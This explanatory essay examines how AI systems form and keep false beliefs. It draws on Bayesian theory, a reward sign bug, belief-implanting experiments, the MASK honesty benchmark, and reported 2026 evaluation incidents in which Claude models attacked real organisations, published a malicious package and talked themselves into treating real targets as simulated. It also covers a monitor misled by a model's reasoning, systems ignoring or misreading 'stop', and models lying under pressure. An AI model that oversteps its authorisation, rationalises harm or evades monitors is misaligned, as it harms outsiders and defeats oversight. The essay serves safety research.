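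Although the exact points lie on the right answer, the posterior favours complicated curves that predict new points badly, and the learner overestimates how accurate its predictions are. In the main experiments, which used many input variables instead of curves, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data to do so when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100. When the assumption about scatter was correct, the additional variables did no harm. The researchers admit that they chose their data to cause this problem, and they leave open how often real data would cause it.

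### Beliefs that stop the system from testing them

A system can consider the true hypothesis and still never collect the evidence for it. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI gives a nonzero prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its definition assumes more computing power than any real computer could have, so its failures don't come from a shortage of computing power.

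For any fixed course of action that a program could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which leaving that course very probably leads to "hell", meaning a reward of zero forever. As long as the agent stays on course, the hell environment produces exactly the same observations as a normal one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent puts the odds at 100 to 1 that it is in the hell environment. Its usual course earns 0.02. It is actually in the normal environment, where leaving that course would earn 1. The agent calculates that leaving is worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, so it stays. What it observes while staying fits both environments equally well, so its odds will still be 100 to 1 after a million days.

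An ideal agent's prior can make it perform very badly. In a game of predicting ones and zeros, the prior can keep AIXI on a strategy that is right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately, so its mistaken beliefs are only about actions it never takes. Those beliefs would not persist if AIXI considered only environments where it could recover from any mistake and if it looked ever further into the future.

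*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds a similar prior by pairing every environment with a copy that punishes any change of course, and giving the copy much more weight. Leike and Hutter call their own version unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose it. But a much weaker belief can have the same effect if the feared loss is large.

For example, suppose a machine that runs a town's water supply assigns a 5 per cent probability to pausing the pumps bursting the mains, an outcome with a value of −1,000. Everything it could ever gain by pausing is worth 10 in total. Pausing then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the machine never pauses, even if pausing is safe. Obeying an instruction to shut down would mean pausing the pumps, which it expects to do more harm than good. Unlike AIXI with the hell prior, though, this machine could learn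 from other towns' records.

Designers could make an agent try things that look unwise. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a version of AIXI with added exploration. Whatever prior it starts with, its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation. To do this, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, where even the best possible performance may be very poor. Few people would want a machine to test its beliefs about a city's water supply this way.

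### When "stop" sounds like approval

A system can also collect plenty of evidence and update its beliefs in the wrong direction. Suppose people say "stop" to 80 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones, but someone has entered the two figures the wrong way round. The system starts with even odds that its plan is good. Several people then independently tell it to stop. Each "stop" should divide the odds that the plan is good by four, but the system multiplies them by four.

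| Times people have said "stop" | Probability that the plan is good, correct model | Probability that the plan is good, reversed model | Chance that the next answer is "stop", either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 79.1% |

After three objections, the system is 98.5 per cent sure that people would be glad of the plan. Carey's building robot dismissed its owner's orders as slips, but this system treats every objection as further evidence that people would be glad. The last column shows that it predicts the next answer equally well whichever model it uses, so checking its predictions would not reveal the mistake.

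In the table, two observers who hear the same answers agree completely about what people will say next, while their opinions of the plan move further apart. Philosophers have hoped that shared evidence would instead bring people with different priors into agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes theorems showing that, under some conditions, two agents must be certain that their opinions will merge, but it also reports the objection that their certainty doesn't make this happen.

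The predictions match exactly because the system started with even odds. Suppose it had independent reason to believe that 70 per cent of its plans are good. With its reversed model, it would expect to hear "stop" 62 per cent of the time over many plans, but would hear it 38 per cent of the time, and that gap could expose the mistake. However, if the system also estimates the share of good plans from people's answers, it will conclude that only 30 per cent are good, and its predictions will fit again.

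The same mistake discourages the system from asking at all. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief about the plan and any pattern of human error. They found that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The condition they print for acting without asking omits a term, but according to their own formulas for the value of each choice, the machine prefers acting to asking when:

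P(good) × P(human wrong if good) × gain > P(bad) × P(human right if bad) × loss

The left side is the loss the machine expects when people block good plans, and the right side is the loss it expects to avoid when they block bad ones. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, with a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad. With the correct human model, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.4, so the machine asks. With the reversed model, the values are 0.4 and 0.1, so it prefers not to ask. If it is even slightly optimistic about its plan, it goes ahead, and it is told to stop only if people object without being asked.

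Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original off-switch paper, argues in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that a model that doesn't know it is misaligned has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people will have plenty of opportunities to correct it. This seems right for the reversed system, which would carry out its plan openly, but telling it to stop won't work. People would have to change its code or switch it off in a way that doesn't depend on how it interprets them. Dragan also assumes that developers will have taught models to ask for oversight before important decisions, and a reversed human model gives a system a reason not to ask.

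### What people do and what they want

A reversed model can also arise outside this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. They assume that a machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching, and ask what it can conclude about the person's wants.

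Behaviour alone is almost no evidence of what a person wants, because any behaviour can be matched to any reward function by some planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. A guest who always reaches for the tea may like tea and be good at getting it. She may also hate tea and be hopeless at avoiding it, or want nothing and act from habit. All three accounts predict the same movements, so watching her can't show which is true. A machine that acts on one of them may do at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

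Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true reward function and the true planner gives a new pair, which describes a person as wanting the opposite of what she really wants and always doing the opposite of what would get it. The two minus signs cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour as the true one, and it takes only slightly more code to write down.

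Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as the one in which the person wants nothing. A realistic explanation has to include a lot of detail about human error. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after looking at the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes a realistic explanation more complicated than the absurd ones. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since what counts as simple depends on the language.

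People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as that someone who screams while touching a hot stove isn't enjoying it. They call these normative assumptions and think designers will have to build some into machines. They are optimistic that a few might be enough.

Language models also depend on a normative assumption, that people mostly mean what they write. They learn what people care about from text in which people discuss their wishes and regrets. Dragan says that ten years earlier she worried that a cleaning robot would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people cared about it, which language models have since learned. Dragan also found that a model's answer could change with the wording. When asked whether it would make people merely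 think they were happy, the model refused if it had to explain its answer and agreed if it could only say yes or no.

Her main worry now is that developers have no reliable way to make this knowledge the target of training. They usually train on human feedback instead, which has errors of its own. In one of her hypothetical cases, an assistant can't get a table at a full restaurant, so it hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with its user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. If the assistant believed that users want a table by any means, the thumbs up would confirm that belief.

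### Three remedies

Designers can give the system more hypotheses, which did no lasting harm in simulations by Milli and colleagues. But Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that extra hypotheses can make things worse if another assumption is wrong. Designers also have to decide how much probability to give each hypothesis, and the result of spreading it evenly depends on how the possibilities are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are under 2 centimetres is one in three, but if every area is equally likely, it is one in five. Measuring the square would settle its size, but no such measurement separates a reversed human model from a correct one, so evidence doesn't change the relative probabilities the designers gave the two models.

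A second remedy is to leave the system unsure about the human model itself. Suppose it gives the reversed model a probability of 90 per cent and the correct one 10 per cent. If three people say "stop", it becomes 89 per cent sure that the plan is good. More protests push this towards 90 per cent but never past it. This gives some protection, since the system will now hold back if a bad plan would do more than nine times as much harm as a good plan would do good. But the system never learns that the reversed model is wrong, because both models predict the answers equally well and so their probabilities don't change.

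Dragan sees the same limit. She thinks keeping a model uncertain about the reward function helps with accidental patterns, such as a few emojis in answers that people happened to like, but not with systematic bias in people's feedback.

A single normative assumption can correct a false belief that a thousand protests can't. Suppose designers tell the system that setting fire to the kitchen is bad, and three people then say "stop" to that plan. Each "stop" is four times as likely under the correct model as under the faulty one, so the correct model's probability rises from 10 to 88 per cent. The system can then interpret protests about other plans much better. This depends on the designers being right about the plan they label, and on the system accepting the label without interpreting it through its faulty model.

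The third remedy is to make the system learn less from each observation when its model looks suspect. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, the system does ordinary Bayesian learning, and with a power of 0, it ignores the evidence. SafeBayes chooses the power by testing how well each one would have predicted the data so far. In the curve-fitting example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary learning, and occasionally better.

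SafeBayes reduces the power only when the posterior stays spread over hypotheses that disagree. It would not do so for the reversed system, whose posterior quickly settles on one answer and whose predictions are good. Setting the power to 0.5 by hand would only slow the mistake, since three protests would still make the system 89 per cent sure that its plan was good.

### Which beliefs competent work tests

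These cases suggest that competent work will correct a false belief if the system considers the truth possible and the work keeps producing observations that are more likely under the truth than under the belief. The guest's search for the cocoa tin was evidence of this kind. If every observation is equally likely under both, the system's odds between them will not change.

| False belief | Does competent work test it? |
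|---|---|
| A protein folds in a certain way | Yes, because medicines based on it fail |
| The caddy contains tea, when it contains coffee | Yes, because the robot opens it to make a drink |
| The guest must want tea or coffee, when she wants cocoa | Not until someone adds cocoa to the list |
| Pausing the pumps may burst the mains | No, because the machine never pauses them |
| "Stop" means that people approve | No, because the correct model predicts the same answers |

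The rule partly supports the idea that capable systems correct themselves, since doing a wider range of work tests more of their beliefs. But a system that negotiates contracts could learn exactly what people will sign and still be wrong about whether signing is good for them. It could predict the same signatures whether it assumed that people sign because they want the deal or that they sign by mistake.

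## What coding and configuration errors have done in real systems

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a mistake at OpenAI much like the one Carey gave his building robot. Researchers were training a language model to continue a passage in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write negative text.

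A reversed reward would usually have produced nonsense. The score in this kind of training combines a rating, here for tone, with a penalty for straying from natural language. Reversing the whole score turns the penalty into a bonus, and nonsense strays furthest. But the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the penalty ended up the right way round. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Text | Tone rating | Penalty | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
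|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and fluent | 5 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −6 |
| Negative and fluent | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Nonsense | −2 | 50 | −52 | 52 | −48 |

Training favours the text with the highest score. With both reversals, the highest-scoring text is fluent and negative. Ziegler and colleagues describe their result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The bug was in the code that calculated the score, and it left the model's command of language intact. The model didn't need any false beliefs to pursue the wrong goal. Carey had assumed that his faulty robot was competent, whereas here an ordinary training run produced a model that wrote competently but had an inverted goal. But this system could only write, so it couldn't stop its developers from fixing the code and retraining it.

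If the bug had reversed only the whole score, any line of output would have revealed it. When an error leaves a system competent, people can find it only by checking what the system is aiming at. That is easy when the aim is a cheerful tone, but people might take years to notice an inverted aim in a system that gives pension advice.

### A false statement in the prompt

A configuration error led to a much more serious case in 2026, and this one involved beliefs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, the computers were in fact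 connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. It grouped these into three incidents, each involving a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

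Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. Early in the run, it suspected that the registry was real and wrote that, if so, publishing would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the computers' date of 2026 as proof that the scene was staged. The package ran on 15 real systems. When security scanners began to install it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

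The model had no reason to find the date suspicious, since a computer on the real internet in 2026 would show that date. It probably did so because a language model learns from text that stops at some point, and may assume that no time has passed since. In a later test by Anthropic, a Claude model reasoned explicitly that the year was 2025, so certificates dated 2026 had to be fake. An outdated belief can therefore lead a model to treat good evidence as support for another false belief.

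For most of its run, the third model, an internal research model, also treated the systems it attacked as part of a simulation. Late in the run it recognised that its target was real and stopped without being prompted.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, because their developers had told them so and tests of this kind often include realistic details. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also noted that only the most recent of the three models stopped, which would fit the idea that more advanced models respond better. But it warned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

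### Whether the models believed it

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, questioned the models at different points and examined their internal states. They now described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when this could do harm.

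One test measured whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. The researchers took each response that the model had received from a computer during the run and showed it to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79 per cent of the responses as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so only three times, or for about 1 per cent of the responses. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

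Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers to a follow-up question acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. That share fell to about 15 per cent some 180 actions later, and was close to zero when the model published the package. A learner using Bayes' rule would not have grown more confident that it was in a simulation. The evidence could not have shifted its odds if it thought the simulation might be a perfect copy of the internet, and should have made it more confident that the internet was real if it expected a simulation to differ.

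In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and, with no new information, lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. Even the lower figure would not justify going ahead if a real attack does far more harm than solving an exercise does good. For example, if solving the exercise does 1 unit of good and attacking a real system does 200 units of harm, then at a 1 per cent chance that the target is real, going ahead has an expected value of 0.99 − 2, or about −1.

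The replays with altered evidence show how far each model's actions depended on what it took to be true:

| Model | Change to the replay | Measure | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | Says that the target may be real | about 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | Acts outside the exercise | about 45% | about 45% |
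| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | Stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target is real, instead of a neutral one | Stops within ten actions | 14% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business is years old | Acts against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Acts against the company | 69% | 23% |

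The new evidence changed Mythos 5's statements but had no clear effect on its actions. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions fairly well, but they tested single yes-or-no questions, while Mythos 5 was many steps into a plan. When the researchers added a line stating that the computer was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief therefore had some influence, but the model had to be nearly certain that it was harming someone before it stopped. This suggests that much of the fault lay in how little weight it gave to possible harm, which is closer to a wrong goal than to a false belief.

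Mythos 5 also showed signs of doubting its own claim that its surroundings were simulated. It acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note, and 13 per cent otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

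The research model comes closer to a plain false belief about the world. It tested at length whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer, and its actions changed when the researchers changed the answer. But the task had also affected its judgement. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence from these tests as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy counted 66 per cent. When the researchers told the model it could give up without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

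They also found that the model's decision to stop, the most encouraging part of the July account, was partly luck. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays that began at the moment it had recognised the real company. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would need about 13 stretches to reach a 50 per cent chance of stopping. If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

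Opus 4.7 usually said, correctly, that the company was real, but mistakenly said that it had permission to attack the company, apparently because it could reach it from inside the exercise. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The work never required it to ask that question, and it raised the matter unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

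These findings weaken the argument that a capable system will correct its own mistakes. Mythos 5 could recognise real systems, and Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but neither did so when it mattered. All three remained technically competent, and their runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic later ran a more controlled comparison of eight models in a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for the older Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1, so the rate neither rose nor fell steadily across generations. These results are hard to apply to the real world because a model that believed it was in a simulation was right this time.

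Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may tend to think they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In the terms used for the drinks robot, they would start with a prior that favours simulation, and the false statement in the prompt would strengthen it. Anthropic had also omitted some exercises from Mythos 5's final training that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

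### The model or the test

Some outside observers put more of the blame on the people who ran the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same firm built all the tests involved. OpenAI's experience supports this. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI models in another Irregular test mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company. Since the same error affected models from two developers, a fault in one developer's training can't be the whole explanation.

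But Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test without this error. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the main incident, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model kept attacking even when told that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged the harm and continued, and its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated.

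AISI's set-up surprised the programmer Simon Willison more than the attacks did. He pointed out that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had not restricted the models' network access, so he thought attacks on real targets were to be expected. He is right that isolating the models would have protected outsiders, and Anthropic says the same about its own incidents. But poor isolation doesn't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. Kumari reports that in replays from one point in the AISI run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time.

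Most of the evidence about the models' beliefs comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents look. Its September account is more credible because it is less flattering than the July one, but Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. METR published two pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, but neither reports the results of this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that risk report. METR's November report, on the speed of Anthropic's research, is separate from its work on the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

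### How people found the errors

Nobody noticed the false statement in the prompt while the tests were running. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test. By then, the earliest of the three incidents was about three months old. Two of the affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

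While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible. The model recognised the problem and tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so, and the run continued. It tried to stop seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

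A program that monitors models for dangerous behaviour might have found such cases sooner, but a model's false account can mislead the monitor as well. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. UK AISI reports that it discovered its incident through the model's actions, when security software detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that staff began to review the model's activity within minutes.

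None of these numbers is an error rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes runs where the model may never have encountered a real system. AISI's nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but for a single model with its filters switched off and open access to the internet. The count also depends on where people look. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would have missed cases where an error misled a model in some other way and the model never went online.

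## What false beliefs training leaves in capable models

A model can also learn falsehoods when its code, prompts and test set-up contain no mistakes. Language models learn from text people have written, and a lot of it is wrong. Later training rewards answers that score well, and those aren't always true. No training set covers every situation, so a model has to extend what it learned to new cases, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a date in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were staged.

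Models can learn false beliefs even from text that is labelled as false. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report, describes models that learned from documents containing six false claims and warnings that the claims were false. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won gold in the 100 metres. The models tended to believe the claims even when the documents repeated the warning many times or appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website. When a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily. When the documents also included specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, the average belief rate was still 39.9 per cent.

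### Why a model guesses

Language models often make up plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions and argue that models keep hallucinating because most tests reward a guess over "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20 per cent chance of being right. On those 40, one model always guesses and the other answers "I don't know".

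| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Admits uncertainty | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model ranks higher even though it makes 32 false statements and the other makes none. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is zero with no penalty, a half when c is 1 and three quarters when c is 3. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored. They don't think adding hallucination tests would be enough, and developers would still have a reason to tune their models for the old tests.

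Some false statements arise earlier, while the model is learning to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that even under ideal conditions, a model that predicts text well can be expected to make things up. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday might correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it then has to complete "She was born on", whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong.

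In this case, the model has made a false statement but doesn't hold a false belief, because its probabilities are right. A machine that consults those probabilities before acting would have reason to check the date. A language model working on a long task may not check, because its earlier statements become part of the text it reasons from, and a guess near the start can later become an assumption.

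### Implanting false facts

Nobody can trace most of a model's errors to the text that caused them. Researchers can study how training produces false beliefs more cleanly by teaching a model a false claim they have chosen. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They started from a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model turned this into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained another model on them as though they were ordinary text. Most of the experiments used 40,000 documents and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time.

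Some of the false facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called "Gateway" in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. Others concerned earlier events, such as the claim that twelve countries bid to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The most blatant, which contradicted basic knowledge, were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that cakes need frozen butter and a 450°F oven, and that the result of a sum depends on where in the world you do it.

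Wang and colleagues asked multiple-choice and open questions about each fact. In their hardest test, they showed the model a true account and a false one and asked which was more likely. The models believed a wide range of false facts, but not the most blatant ones. Haiku used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but recognised that the law was false when it saw both accounts.

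Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They added a category of subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The examples below use the false baking temperature, but the results cover all the facts.

| Test | Example | Result after training on the documents |
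|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | The model usually applied the false fact, unless it was blatant |
| Indirect consequence | Describe heat safety rules in a commercial bakery | The false fact affected the answer |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | The false fact affected the estimate |
| Warning | "You were just finetuned on something false" | Belief fell only slightly |
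| Critique | Find the errors in a text that assumes the false fact | The model usually missed them, unless the fact was blatant |
| Debate | Defend the answer for four turns against another model | The model kept most beliefs and often argued back |
| Ordinary truth probe | Read the internal states for signs of truth | Most false facts looked true |
| Stricter probe | Search for any internal difference from real knowledge | Most false facts stood out, but the most plausible did not |

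Slocum and colleagues compared training a model to believe a false fact with stating the fact in the prompt. The prompted model gave answers similar to the trained model's in practical tasks, but it often dropped the fact when challenged. They also tried editing the parts of the network that store a fact, which worked poorly on nearly every test.

The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the facts that the stricter probe flagged. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe responded to this difference.

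*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports shallower effects. Implanted facts changed answers to direct questions but not behaviour in later tasks. The variety of the training documents might explain some of the difference. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of a single text instead of varied documents, the model's answers to direct questions about the fact barely changed, but it was much less likely to apply the fact in indirect reasoning.

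### Which facts resisted

How easily the model came to believe a false fact depended largely on how plausible it already found that fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability Llama gave to the false answers before training accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most tests. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatant falsehoods needed more.

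So far this resembles Bayesian learning from a low prior, except that a Bayesian learner would also discount documents it could tell were fake, and the models hardly did. When asked, Llama rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues then began every document with a notice that someone had inserted it to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether to trust the documents, the model easily recognised them as false.

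The model did not form the false belief when the researchers trained it on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, it no longer treated the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. Whether a model comes to believe a falsehood can therefore depend more on how the training text presents it than on whether the model could have detected it.

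### What happened to the models' other abilities

Wang and colleagues tested the altered models on general knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and several measures of safety. They found little change in Haiku and Llama, but GPT-4o-mini lost a lot of ability. They attribute this loss mainly to the cruder training method OpenAI's service required.

Researchers taught models false instructions for dangerous tasks, including making methamphetamine and the poison ricin, so that anyone who got past the models' refusals would receive useless advice. The models nearly always gave the false version when tricked into answering, but their scores on college chemistry questions didn't fall. A standard chemistry exam would therefore not have revealed that the models were wrong about these two substances.

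More sensitive tests do find side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, while their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within the margin of error. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, where 1 means the model treats a statement as true. After the model learned about an invented dwarf planet, its average score for unrelated true statements fell from 0.90 to 0.76, while its average for unrelated false statements rose only from 0.02 to 0.03.

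A model can also bring up an implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that a drug for motor neurone disease had done very well in trials, and it mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training and putting a special marker before each invented document greatly reduced this problem. They could also often find an implanted fact by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs. This probably worked because many of the invented documents described the fact as surprising, so it may not reveal errors that a model picked up from ordinary text.

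### False beliefs and lies

A model that says something false may believe it, or it may be lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores false beliefs and lies separately. It first asks for the model's belief in a neutral way, then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model has been dishonest, whether or not its belief was true.

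For example, suppose a drug has failed its trial and the model is writing publicity for the manufacturer:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug failed | The drug failed | True | Honest |
| The drug failed | The drug worked | True | Dishonest |
| The drug worked | The drug worked | False | Honest |
| The drug worked | The drug failed | False | Dishonest |

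In the last row, the model tells the truth by accident while trying to deceive. An ordinary accuracy test of the publicity would treat the second and third rows alike, although they need different remedies. Better information could help the model in the third row, but the model in the second row already has the right information.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. For example, some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it will invent statistics or defend a false statement it made earlier. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples.

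Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many leading models scored well on existing tests of truthfulness but lied readily under pressure. These results date from March 2025, so they don't show how honest the latest models are.

The method assumes that the model answers the neutral question sincerely. This is reasonable when nothing in the question gives the model a reason to lie, but harder to rely on when the model suspects a test. If the model tells the same lie both times, the benchmark mistakenly classifies it as honest with a false belief.

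### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

Correct rewards don't guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave examples of systems that did well in training by pursuing an unintended goal, and kept pursuing it competently when the situation changed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a program that played a video game and was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. In training, the program nearly always got the coin when it reached the end of the level. It learned to go to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the coin was no longer there.

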